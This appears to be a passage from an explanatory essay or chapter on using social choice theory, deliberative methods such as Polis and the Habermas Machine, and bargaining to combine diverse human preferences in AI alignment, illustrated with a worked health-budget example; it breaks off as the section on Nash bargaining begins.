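If the public settles such questions instead of the developer, someone has to turn a very large number of answers into one decision. The most direct way is to count them by a rule that everyone knows in advance. People can then see how much each person's answer counts, and anyone who distrusts the result can repeat the count.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting and other rules for combining preferences. Its theorems establish which properties each rule guarantees and which combinations of properties no rule can guarantee. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues called on developers to use the theory when the people who give a model feedback disagree.

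### One budget, three winners

Suppose an AI system allocates a region's health budget and must favour hospitals (A), rural clinics (B) or prevention (C). The region has 100 residents in three groups, and the table shows how much each member of a group would benefit from each option.

| Group | Hospitals (A) | Rural clinics (B) | Prevention (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 people | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 35 people | 0 | 10 | 2 |
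| 20 people | 0 | 3 | 10 |

If each person ranks the options by her own benefit, hospitals win with 45 votes under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins. A runoff drops prevention, which has the fewest first choices, and holds a second vote between the other two. The 20 people who ranked prevention first prefer clinics to hospitals, so clinics win by 55 to 45.

If the residents compare the options two at a time, prevention beats hospitals by 55 to 45 and clinics by 65 to 35. Prevention also wins the Borda count, which here gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. It gets 120 points, and the others get 90 each. But adding up the benefits puts hospitals first again, with 450 units against 410 for clinics and 360 for prevention.

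So every option wins under some reasonable rule, although nobody's views have changed. Hospitals have the most supporters and the largest total benefit, but 55 people rank them last. Nobody ranks prevention last, but it does very little for 80 of the 100 people.

The total also depends on information that rankings leave out. If the 45 hospital supporters got 9 units from prevention instead of 2, they would still rank the options in the same order, but prevention's total would rise from 360 to 675, putting it far ahead. A designer who wants to maximise total benefit therefore has to know how strongly people feel. She also has to assume that 10 units for one person are worth the same as 10 for another, which she can't check with any ballot.

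### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to hope for a better rule that avoids these conflicts. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that there are limits to how good a rule based on rankings can be. In its standard modern form, his theorem concerns rules that take the rankings of a finite group of at least two voters, over at least three options, and produce a collective ranking. It sets four conditions:

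- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and consistent, so if the group ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

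Arrow proved that every rule meeting all four conditions makes one person a dictator. Whenever that person prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y, whatever everyone else wants.

The Borda count fails the independence condition. Suppose one of the 45 hospital supporters moves prevention below clinics, to last place. Clinics gain a point and now lead hospitals 91 to 90, although no voter has changed how she ranks clinics against hospitals.

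Comparing options two at a time avoids this problem but can produce an inconsistent ranking, even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. If 45 people rank hospitals first, clinics second and prevention third, another 35 rank clinics first, prevention second and hospitals third, and the other 20 rank prevention first, hospitals second and clinics third, then hospitals beat clinics by 65 to 35, clinics beat prevention by 80 to 20, and prevention beats hospitals by 55 to 45. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

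Arrow's theorem rules out any general rule for rankings that has all of these attractive properties. Someone has to decide which property to give up, and an engineer who doesn't know about the theorem may make that decision by accident. The theorem doesn't show that voting is meaningless or that all rules are equally bad. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule works well, or to adding up benefits, which uses more than rankings. Cycles also can't occur when voters all place the options along the same line, such as from less to more spending, and like an option less the further it is from their ideal.

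### Voting for something else

People may also misreport their preferences. In the runoff above, clinics win, which is the worst result for the 45 hospital supporters. Suppose 16 of them rank prevention first instead. First choices are now 29 for hospitals, 35 for clinics and 36 for prevention, so hospitals drop out. The other 29 hospital supporters prefer prevention to clinics, and prevention wins the runoff by 65 to 35. All 45 are better off than if everyone had been honest.

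Thirteen people would have been enough to change the result. After 12 have switched, hospitals lead prevention by 33 to 32 and clinics still win, so the thirteenth voter changes the result by misreporting her ranking.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers every rule that lets voters rank the options in any order and picks one winner without using chance, provided at least three options can win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, where one voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win, or a rule under which a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

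Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem. If the 20 prevention supporters report a benefit of 6 from clinics instead of 3, the clinics' total rises to 470 and passes the hospitals' 450. The 20 then get 3 units each instead of nothing.

But the theorem doesn't apply in several cases. With two options, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. If the question is what percentage of the budget hospitals should get, a region can use the median answer. For example, if five people want 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 percent, the median is 40, and the person who wants 90 can't raise it by asking for 100. A rule can also use chance. Under random dictatorship, the system draws one ballot at random and follows it, so everyone has a reason to name her true favourite. In the health example, this would give an average total benefit of 418. It might be acceptable for thousands of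 small decisions, but few people would want to settle a whole year's hospital funding that way.

The theorem also doesn't show how often manipulation will happen. The 13 hospital supporters need to coordinate and to know roughly how everyone else will vote. The theorem is a reason to check how easily people could manipulate a particular rule, but a poor reason to let the developer decide instead.

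### The voting rule inside RLHF

Developers already add up preferences, whether or not they think of it as voting. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine learning systems combine people's preferences without anyone openly examining the rule they use. The most important example is RLHF, which trains a model on raters' choices between pairs of answers.

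RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. This is a sensible way to estimate what raters want if they all share the same preferences and sometimes make mistakes, but if their preferences differ, it becomes a voting rule that combines them into one set of scores.

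*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule is the Borda count, provided that the developer has enough data, compares every pair of answers equally often and lets each answer have its own score. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the scores rank answers by how often they win on average, which is the same ranking that the Borda count gives.

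In the health example, hospitals win 45% of their comparisons with each of the other options. Clinics also average 45%, winning 55% against hospitals and 35% against prevention. Prevention averages 60%, winning 55% against hospitals and 65% against clinics. The fitted scores are 0 for hospitals, 0 for clinics and about 0.41 for prevention, since 1/(1 + e^−0.41) is about 0.60. A system trained on the residents' choices in this way would favour prevention, the option with the smallest total benefit.

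Small technical choices can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce several raters' labels to the majority's choice, discarding the size of the majority. Fitting the scores to these majority choices gives the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. Clinics would then rank above hospitals instead of tying with them.

Some people defend the Borda count because it favours compromises over options that divide people. A common criticism is that it also favours blandness. For a chatbot, an answer nobody minds could beat one that many people find excellent and others dislike.

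### Reversing a unanimous preference

In practice, a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes each score from the answer's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose score is a weighted sum of these features. It proves that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a large family of similar losses, can produce a model that ranks Y above X even when every rater prefers X. The trained model can also contradict the majority's ranking when that ranking is consistent and the model could have matched it.

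*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of how this can happen, with one rater and a limit on the size of the weights. To put it in numbers, suppose the rater values an answer at 0.5 times its detail plus 1 times its accuracy. The first answer has detail 1 and accuracy 0, the second has 0 for both, and the third has detail −0.1 and accuracy 0.1. She values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she ranks the third above the second. But the answers differ most in detail, so training puts nearly all the weight on detail. The third answer then scores about −0.09 and falls below the second. When several raters disagree, their disagreement can keep the weights small and cause the same error without an explicit limit.

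Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the problem can occur with more flexible models, including formulas that use powers of the features up to any fixed limit and some simple neural networks. It disappears in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences between answers are equally large, so collecting more balanced data may help. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent majority.

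Other researchers have changed the rule itself. Ge and colleagues build the collective ranking from the top down, based on how many pairwise contests each answer wins, and never place an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. Their method only works for rankings that a weighted sum of features can reproduce. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this requirement by allowing small corrections to individual answers' scores and measuring how large the corrections must be. Since nobody can prepare corrections for unseen answers, they also train a version that works without them. On one set of real preference data, this version had about 16% fewer violations than ordinary training. They also found an incorrect value in the 2024 proof, but say it can be corrected and the result still holds.

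These theorems prove that failures are possible, not that they are common. Raters rarely agree unanimously, and developers usually train the features along with the weights. But a training method that can violate a unanimous preference fails a minimal requirement that every standard voting rule meets.

### How much benefit comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far a method that uses only comparisons can fall short of the best average benefit. In the health example, prevention gives an average benefit of 3.6 and hospitals 4.5, a ratio of 1.25. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio across all possible populations.

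They assume that each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that her choices follow her own Bradley-Terry model. She picks X over Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(X) − u(Y)))), where u is her benefit and β measures how reliably she picks the answer she prefers. If β is 5 and the answers differ by 0.2 in benefit, she picks the better one about 73% of the time.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get only about 40% of the benefit they could have had. This is because different populations can produce the same choices. For example, if half the raters pick X, all the raters may be indifferent, or half may love X while the other half hate it.

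When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum. Developers usually keep the trained model close to its earlier behaviour, and with that restriction RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. For some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no upper limit.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the minimum in both settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, rather than giving each answer a score. In the Condorcet cycle above, it would choose hospitals 60% of the time, clinics 10% and prevention 30%. Against any single option, this mix wins as often as it loses. Its better worst-case guarantee doesn't always lead to a better result, though. In the original health example, prevention beats both other options, so Nash learning would choose it too and get the same 360 units as RLHF.

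A good average can also hide bad results for one group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present a method that lets a model answer groups differently and matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group's ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method could work well for a chatbot, which can give two people different answers, but not for a region that has to share one budget.

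### Choosing the rule deliberately

One response is to treat a finished AI system as a voting rule and test it like one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as a function that takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and produces an output. The paper turns the standard conditions of social choice theory into measurements. For example, a tester could compare a system's output with the one it produces without using anyone's preferences. If everyone prefers the output produced without their preferences, consulting them has made the output worse.

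Another of their tests is whether voting can leave someone worse off than staying at home, and in the runoff it can. If 26 of the 45 hospital supporters stay at home, first choices are 19 for hospitals, 35 for clinics and 20 for prevention. Hospitals drop out, their 19 votes go to prevention, and prevention beats clinics by 39 to 35. The 26 who stayed at home prefer this to a win for clinics, which is the result when they vote.

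Taking measurements like these is more realistic than demanding a proof about a system that behaves unpredictably. But the tester needs to know which of two outputs each person would prefer. If another AI model supplies those judgements, its mistakes affect the test results.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work backward from the results a designer wants to the training that would produce them. They assume that each person's preferences are a set of weights on shared features. A model's effects then reduce to a single list of numbers, called its impact, and each person's benefit is the sum of those numbers, weighted by her preferences. The designer can set a condition, such as a limit on how much anyone may lose, and find the training rule that gives the largest total benefit while meeting that condition.

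The health example shows how much such a condition might lower the total. Suppose the system makes many funding decisions and can favour different options at different times. Always favouring hospitals gives an average total of 450, but 55 people get nothing. If the designer requires an average of at least 2 units for each person, the best mix favours hospitals about 68% of the time, clinics 17% and prevention 15%, and the total falls only to about 430. Someone still has to choose the minimum. A bargaining approach would instead start from what each group would get without an agreement.

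Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a separate majority vote on each two-way choice gives nobody a reason to lie. But their approach needs a good estimate of each person's or group's preferences, including their strength, which anonymous comparisons don't provide.

### Who votes, and on what

Every result so far takes the list of voters as given. Suppose the region also has 30 small children who would benefit from the three options exactly as the 20 prevention supporters do. Counting them raises the totals to 450 for hospitals, 500 for clinics and 660 for prevention. Hospitals drop from first place to last, even though the rule for adding up is the same. A ballot of adults would leave out the children's benefits unless parents voted on their children's behalf.

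Bachmann and colleagues argue that everyone affected by a system should count, possibly with different weights at different stages of development. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights, but choosing the council's members raises the bootstrapping problem again.

Adding an option can also change which of the others wins. Suppose an official adds a second clinic plan, identical to the first except that it costs slightly more, and everyone ranks it just below the original. The Borda count now gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. The original clinic plan gets 190 points and prevention gets 185, so clinics win only because the duplicate was added. Under plurality, a duplicate can instead make the original option lose. If the official lists two hospital plans and their supporters divide 23 to 22, clinics win with 35.

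This is a practical problem for RLHF, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. But it requires a measure of how similar two answers are, which people may also disagree about. For example, a program may rate two replies about abortion as almost identical because they differ in one word, even if a reader would find them very different.

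Finally, counting only people's preferences about outcomes may be too narrow. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, argue that people also care how a decision is made. One resident might accept hospitals only if everyone had a vote, while another wants hospitals however the decision is made, yet their ballots would look the same. Preferences can also rest on a mistake about what prevention achieves, or on low expectations, as when people who have always lived far from a doctor no longer ask for one. Voting rules count such preferences as they are, though discussion might change them.

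### Changing the public to change the machine

If an AI system follows society's values, people have a reason to change what it counts as society's values. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) groups the ways of doing this by whether they affect who counts, how the system measures their values, or how it combines them. A designer could count only allies, ask loaded questions or draw unfair voting districts. Someone outside the project could change the population itself by forcing rivals to assimilate or, in the extreme case, by killing them. A system that followed the values of everyone alive would then adopt the killers' values.

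Dividing voters into districts can reverse the result in the health example. In a straight vote, clinics beat hospitals by 55 to 45. But if a designer divides the 100 residents into five districts of 20, with 11 hospital supporters in each of four districts and one in the fifth, hospitals win four of the five districts. A developer could do something similar by grouping users by country, age or type of subscription and giving each group one vote.

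Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes the aggregate in the way the person acting wants. Teaching ethics can therefore count as manipulation, and he thinks it is often good. So the system needs a standard for telling acceptable from unacceptable influence. He argues that this standard can't come from society's aggregate values, because it helps determine them. Designers have to choose it some other way, or use an ethical framework that doesn't depend on adding up values.

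Elections face most of the same threats, and countries have developed defences such as public voter rolls, independent boundary commissions and courts that can order a new vote. These defences often fail, but they let people who aren't candidates make some of the decisions about an election. A developer that surveys its own users, writes the questions and chooses the formula makes all the equivalent decisions itself, so publishing the formula would let outsiders check only the last step.

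## Deliberation

A published formula lets outsiders check how a developer counts people's answers, but the answers may still be hasty or rest on a mistake. Deliberative democrats want people to have a chance to think before anyone counts their views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, traces this tradition to thinkers such as Jürgen Habermas, James Fishkin and John Dryzek. They hold that a collective decision is more legitimate the more it comes from a free and equal exchange of reasons among people who are willing to change their minds. A vote may still settle the matter, but the losers will have heard the reasons for the result and had a chance to answer them.

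Discussion can change the result of a vote even if the voting rule stays the same. In the health example, 45 residents put hospitals first, 35 clinics and 20 prevention, so hospitals win under plurality. Suppose the residents meet, and 15 hospital supporters and 5 clinic supporters come to prefer prevention. Hospitals and clinics now have 30 first choices each and prevention has 40, so prevention wins under the same rule.

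Whether this is an improvement depends on why those 20 people changed their votes. They may have learned that prevention would keep many of them out of hospital, in which case the first vote rested on a mistake. But a confident speaker may have embarrassed them into agreeing. The ballots are the same in both cases, so advocates of deliberation care a lot about how the organisers run the discussion.

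### Mini-publics and deliberative polls

A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who learn about a question, discuss it and then recommend or decide. One kind, the citizens' assembly, usually has 50 to 200 members and writes recommendations. Fishkin developed another kind, the deliberative poll, to measure how opinions change when people have time and information.

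The organisers of a deliberative poll draw a random sample, often of a few hundred people, and ask for their opinions in a questionnaire. They then send everyone briefing material that sets out the case for each option. The participants meet in small groups, where a trained moderator stops anyone from dominating, and each group prepares questions for a panel of experts with different views. At the end, the participants fill in the same questionnaire again. They don't have to agree on anything, because the result is the change between the two sets of answers.

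Selection by lot gives only a rough copy of the population. If half the population holds a view, usually between 43% and 57% of a random sample of 200 will hold it. A community that makes up 2% of the population would have about four members in that sample and a 2% chance of having none. In an assembly of 50, the community's chance of having no members is 36%. People can also decline the invitation. Organisers can correct for age, sex or education, but the people who accept may still be more interested in politics than those who don't.

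*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews studies in which participants learned facts about policy, moved towards more moderate positions and became less hostile to their political opponents. Much of this evidence comes from people who took part, so it is a weaker guide to how everyone else would react to the result.

Advocates think the method suits questions about AI. Few people have thought about how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes and opinions, so an ordinary poll would mostly collect first reactions. Such questions also have no obvious list of answers. Voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could only choose between staying in the European Union and leaving it, but *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that an option in between might have had much more support. A mini-public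 can write such an option itself, but it needs moderators, a venue and pay for its members, so even well-funded ones rarely exceed a few hundred people. Several AI tools are meant to remove that limit.

### Polis

Polis is an open-source website where people write short statements about a topic and vote on each other's. They can't reply to one another, which removes an easy way for arguments to start. Taiwan's vTaiwan programme has used it to inform government policy.

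The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and most of the table stays empty. If 10,000 people write 2,000 statements and each person votes on 50, they fill 2.5% of the table, so the software has to choose which statements to show each person next. It also places people who vote alike near one another on a map, divides them into clusters, and looks for statements with high approval in every cluster.

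Suppose 100 people fall into two clusters, 70 who mostly care about hospitals and 30 who mostly care about clinics. "Build the new ward" is approved by 95% of the first cluster and 10% of the second, or 69.5% of everyone. "Publish waiting times for every hospital and clinic" is approved by 65% of the first and 60% of the second, or 63.5% of everyone. The ward is more popular overall, but if the score is the product of the two clusters' approval rates, publishing waiting times scores higher, at 0.39 to the ward's 0.095.

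This finds agreement that an ordinary count would not show, but the agreement may not help with the decision at hand. Agreeing to publish waiting times, for example, doesn't settle how to divide the budget. The rule also protects only the clusters the software has drawn. If eight wheelchair users are spread across both clusters, a statement can win support in each while all eight oppose it.

In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) compares the algorithms behind such platforms to a parliament's rules of order, because both govern who says what and when. He complains that hardly anyone has studied which algorithms the platforms should use. The choice can affect the outcome, since a statement shown to only 30 people can't gather much support, however good it is.

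### The Habermas Machine

Polis selects among statements that people have written, whereas the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, writes new ones. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winning statement.

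The system does this four times, and the members rank the four winning drafts themselves. They write criticisms of the top-ranked draft, the system produces revised versions, and the members vote again. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

The researchers trained the system with 2,110 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through a crowdsourcing site. People over 65 were under-represented. In the experiments, groups endorsed the system's statements more than those written by human mediators. The mediators took several minutes to write a statement, while the system took seconds. Group members were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them more. The researchers found similar results in a sample representative of the British population.

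Language models have improved a great deal since then, but better writing wouldn't remove the experiment's other limits. The groups were tiny, the participants never spoke to one another, and nothing in their lives depended on the result.

The result for minorities was also only an average. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the system's voting rule, the Schulze method, lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which people see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if 51% of people prefer it to the neutral ones.

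### Five statements for a hundred people

Five people can often agree on one statement, but a hundred people who disagree about abortion probably can't. Fish and colleagues therefore look for a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. They call this generative social choice because it combines voting theory with a model that can write new options.

The language model predicts a score for how well a given statement captures a particular person's view. Given a group and a number r, it also writes the statement whose r-th highest score in the group is as high as possible. With r = 20, it tries to write a statement that at least 20 people in the group like very much. With r equal to the size of the whole group, it tries to make the lowest score as high as possible, which favors views the whole group shares.

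To represent 100 people with five statements, the system requests a statement with r = 20, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

This procedure guarantees what is called balanced justified representation. If any 20 people would all give some possible statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them ends up with a statement she scores at 8 or more. This person is the first of the 20 to be set aside by the system, or one of the first if several are set aside in the same round. All 20 were still available when that round began, so the model could have written the statement they all like. Whatever it wrote instead must also score at least 8 with each of the 20 people who received it, including her.

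The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those no participant thought of. No ordinary voting rule can offer this. But the guarantee gives each person little protection. Once one member of a group of 20 has a good statement, the other 19 are too few to claim another, and they might all get statements they dislike.

In practice, the results were much better than this minimum. Fish and colleagues wrote five statements about abortion from the opinions of 100 American residents, then showed them to 100 others. In the second group, 84 said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

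The proof assumes that the model does both jobs perfectly. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for a model that makes mistakes. If the model's predictions are off by at most 0.25 points and its statements fall at most 0.5 points short of the best possible, the promised score drops by 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1 point. A group may also have to be larger before the guarantee covers it. The weaker guarantee is reassuring if the errors are small for everyone, but a model may predict some people's views much less accurately than others'.

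A list of five statements describes a disagreement well but doesn't resolve it, and a region that has to pass a budget needs a single answer.

### One statement that no group can block

Chooi and colleagues look for a single statement of common ground, which they define by what groups can veto. Their definition adapts the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group with a share t of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the options to it. A small group can therefore block only the options its members like least, and the number it can block grows with its size.

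In the original health example, the 45 hospital supporters can block clinics if they all prefer more than 55% of the options to clinics. They prefer both of the other options, which is 67%, so they can block it. The other 55 residents need more than 45% to block hospitals, and they can because they all prefer both clinics and prevention to hospitals. Nobody can block prevention, because no group of residents agrees that both of the other options are better.

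When the number of possible statements is unlimited, the shares are proportions of the statements a chosen language model would write. If 99% of its statements are neutral and 1% insult a minority, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insults.

To find a statement that survives, the organisers draw many statements from the model, pick a person at random and delete the statement she likes least. They repeat this with another random person until one statement is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of statements needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. It depends on a tolerance, ε, which is added to the share that a group needs to block a statement. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, their formula gives about 10,800 statements. That is too many for a person to read, so in practice organisers would have to use far fewer or let a model predict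 people's choices.

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on 100 simulated voters with different backgrounds, using a language model to play each voter and write a statement for them. They gave each method only 20 voters and 20 statements. They scored each winner by the smallest tolerance at which no group could block it, so lower is better. On abortion, a veto method averaged 0.0008, the Borda count 0.0075, the Schulze method 0.0108 and plurality 0.0865. A statement picked at random scored 0.0609, better than plurality. The veto method's success is unsurprising because it is designed to pick statements that groups can't block, which is what the score measures.

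Compromises that a language model wrote itself gave more worrying results. When the model saw the 20 statements and wrote its own on abortion, its statements averaged 0.0055 with a mixed population. With only conservative voters, they averaged 0.2313, worse than a random statement at 0.1751. Chooi and colleagues had expected this problem, because developers train models to suit the general public. A town whose views differ from the general public's could get a compromise that doesn't suit its residents.

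The choice of model matters even if real people do all the deleting. Suppose 80% of the statements it writes favour hospitals, 10% clinics and 10% prevention. The 45 hospital supporters now prefer 80% of the statements to any about prevention, so they can block prevention. The other 55 residents prefer only 20% of the statements to those about hospitals, so they can no longer block hospitals. Hospitals win, although nobody's preferences have changed. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the mix of statements broadly acceptable, so voters would first have to agree on the mix.

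### What a summary can lose

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland are optimistic that AI can bring deliberation to far more people. A model can prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise thousands of contributions and keep the discussion civil, and each extra participant requires a little computing instead of a moderator's time. They prefer tools that discover agreement among people's own statements over tools that generate the agreement. By that standard, Polis is safer than the Habermas Machine. They concede that models flatter their users and under-represent minorities in summaries, and that these tools have worked in carefully designed settings but not yet reliably elsewhere.

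Weinberg sees similar promise. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, which its staff could hardly have done alone. But he thinks public bodies lack the expertise to check such tools and have no recognised standard to check them against.

Weinberg imagines a state that asks the public about health care and gets 15,000 responses in three languages. People disagree about whether rural clinics or urban hospitals should come first, but the AI summary reports broad support for "expanding healthcare infrastructure". It also files many Spanish speakers' comments about undocumented residents' access to care under affordability. Neither the participants nor the organisers can easily detect these errors. They would be a nuisance in a consultation about park benches, but when a consultation helps to decide who gets treatment,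 they would give people good reason to reject the result. Weinberg wants participants to see how the tool classified their contributions and to correct it before officials read the summary. He would also bar any tool that protects rare and dissenting views less well than human readers do.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, are more sceptical. They agree that accurate summaries would help governments listen. But models tend to pick up what many people say and miss what only a few say, and one comment about a village that would lose its only dialysis unit may matter more than a thousand requests for shorter waits. Human readers also miss things, but they don't all miss the same things. If 20 officials read 500 comments each, one official's blind spot affects 500 comments, while a model's affects all 10,000.

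They object more strongly to letting a model combine people's opinions into a decision. Like Revel and Pénigaud, they point out that people can check a vote count but not how a language model reached its answer. They add that another run might have produced a different compromise, and that someone may have manipulated the model with instructions hidden in a comment. The losing side therefore has little reason to accept defeat. This objection is strongest when a model writes the compromise. It is weaker against the veto procedure, at least if real people do the deleting in public, but it applies again if a model predicts their choices.

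Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics is short of proposals. People may approve of a generated statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement. A system that predicts people's reactions from an opening survey treats their views as fixed, so it leaves out the part of deliberation where people meet an opponent and change their minds.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland cite Lazar and Manuali with approval and agree that language models should be kept away from formal decisions. The two sides do disagree about online discussion. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people compromise mainly when they meet face to face, while Enríquez, Pei and Pentland point to evidence that well-designed online meetings can work about as well.

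### Democracy without politics

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks both the tools and the arguments about them start from too narrow an idea of democracy. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which draws on his work with Hahrie Han, he complains that people in AI keep returning to random selection and polite discussion. Real democracies consist largely of parties, movements and interest groups that struggle over power and money. At best, democracy keeps that struggle peaceful and gets some fair policies out of it.

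Farrell offers an explanation that he calls speculative. A mini-public is a small, imperfect copy of a large population, and engineers work with such copies every day, so improving one looks like a problem they know how to solve. It also gives a company a cheap way to get advice on awkward questions, such as when a chatbot may criticise a politician, while keeping decisions about releases and profits off the agenda.

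The American rules for allocating donated kidneys came from a more political process. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families forced their way in. The groups wanted different things and argued for about a decade before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. Unlike the members of a panel that disbands after two weekends, they had to keep dealing with one another, which gave them a reason to make concessions.

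But an argument that lasts a decade might outlast a dozen versions of an AI model. Interest groups also speak for people who are organised, whereas a lottery can pick a night-shift cleaner who belongs to no union, party or patients' association. Farrell and Han's argument is a good reason not to replace parties and movements with mini-publics, but it leaves room for using both.

### Binding people who took no part

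Suppose a region of a million people lets a mini-public of 200 divide its health budget. Each resident has the same 1 in 5,000 chance of selection and can see that the lottery is fair. This is a kind of equality, but a weaker one than Christiano's public equality requires, because only the 200 people selected can vote on the budget.

Defenders can reply that the panel decides what everyone would have decided with the same time and information. If the panel's members change their minds as the residents did earlier, 40% of them will favour prevention, while 45% of the public outside the panel will still favour hospitals. The panel may well be the better guide, but experts make the same argument, and Estlund's reply to them applies here too.

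Farrell takes a related point from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. A body that represents people by resembling them provides information about what they think, but nobody has authorised it to act for them, and it doesn't have to answer to them afterwards. Residents who hate the new budget can vote out a minister, but the panel will have disbanded by the time they read about the budget.

A mini-public can also get authority from the electorate or a legislature. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and the electorate then decided in a 2018 referendum. A legislature could also give a panel limited power in advance and keep the right to overrule it, much as the law lets a jury convict someone but allows an appeal. In both cases, people outside the panel keep some control. These arrangements work less well for a chatbot with users in every country,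 because no world legislature exists to delegate the power or take it back.

Whoever convenes the panel also influences the result. If the region's government asks whether to fund hospitals or clinics and leaves prevention out of its briefing, even the most careful panel may not consider prevention.

### Keeping pace with millions of decisions

Deliberation is much slower than decision-making by AI. If a system decides a million benefit claims a year, and an assembly of 100 citizens can settle ten in a four-day meeting, replacing the system would take 100,000 assemblies and ten million participants each year.

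AI tools save organisers more time than they save participants. If 100,000 people each spend 15 minutes on one question, they spend 25,000 hours in total. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland accept that people can't rush understanding one another without losing much of its value. Simulating citizens would be faster, but no real person would have reconsidered their views.

Larger groups could work in layers. A thousand people might sit at 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among groups of ten tables, and finally among all of them. Participants could check the statement at every stage. But if one person at each table raises the same concern and the other nine leave it out of their statement, the concern disappears in the first round even though 100 people share it.

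Mini-publics are therefore much better suited to setting standing rules than to deciding single cases. A panel could decide how much weight the budget system should give to pain relief compared with extra years of life, and the system could apply that weight thousands of times. The rule won't cover every case, so when a new drug relieves pain but shortens life slightly, the system or its operator has to interpret what the panel meant. A second panel could review a sample of 100 such decisions each year and change the rule where the results look wrong. The review would take its members a few days, but some patients would have lived with a mistake for a year before it was corrected.

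## Bargaining and fair agreement

When hospitals win the vote on the health budget, 55 of the 100 residents get nothing. A panel might choose better than the voters did, but some people would still have to accept a choice they dislike. The aim in bargaining theory is a settlement that leaves every party better off than it would be with no deal. Each party, including minorities that a vote would override, then has its own reason to accept the result. Such a settlement is possible for the health budget if the region can divide the money.

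### Nash's solution

The standard theory, from the mathematician John Nash, starts with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the negotiation fails. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point. For two people, this product is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u is a person's benefit from the deal and d is her benefit without one.

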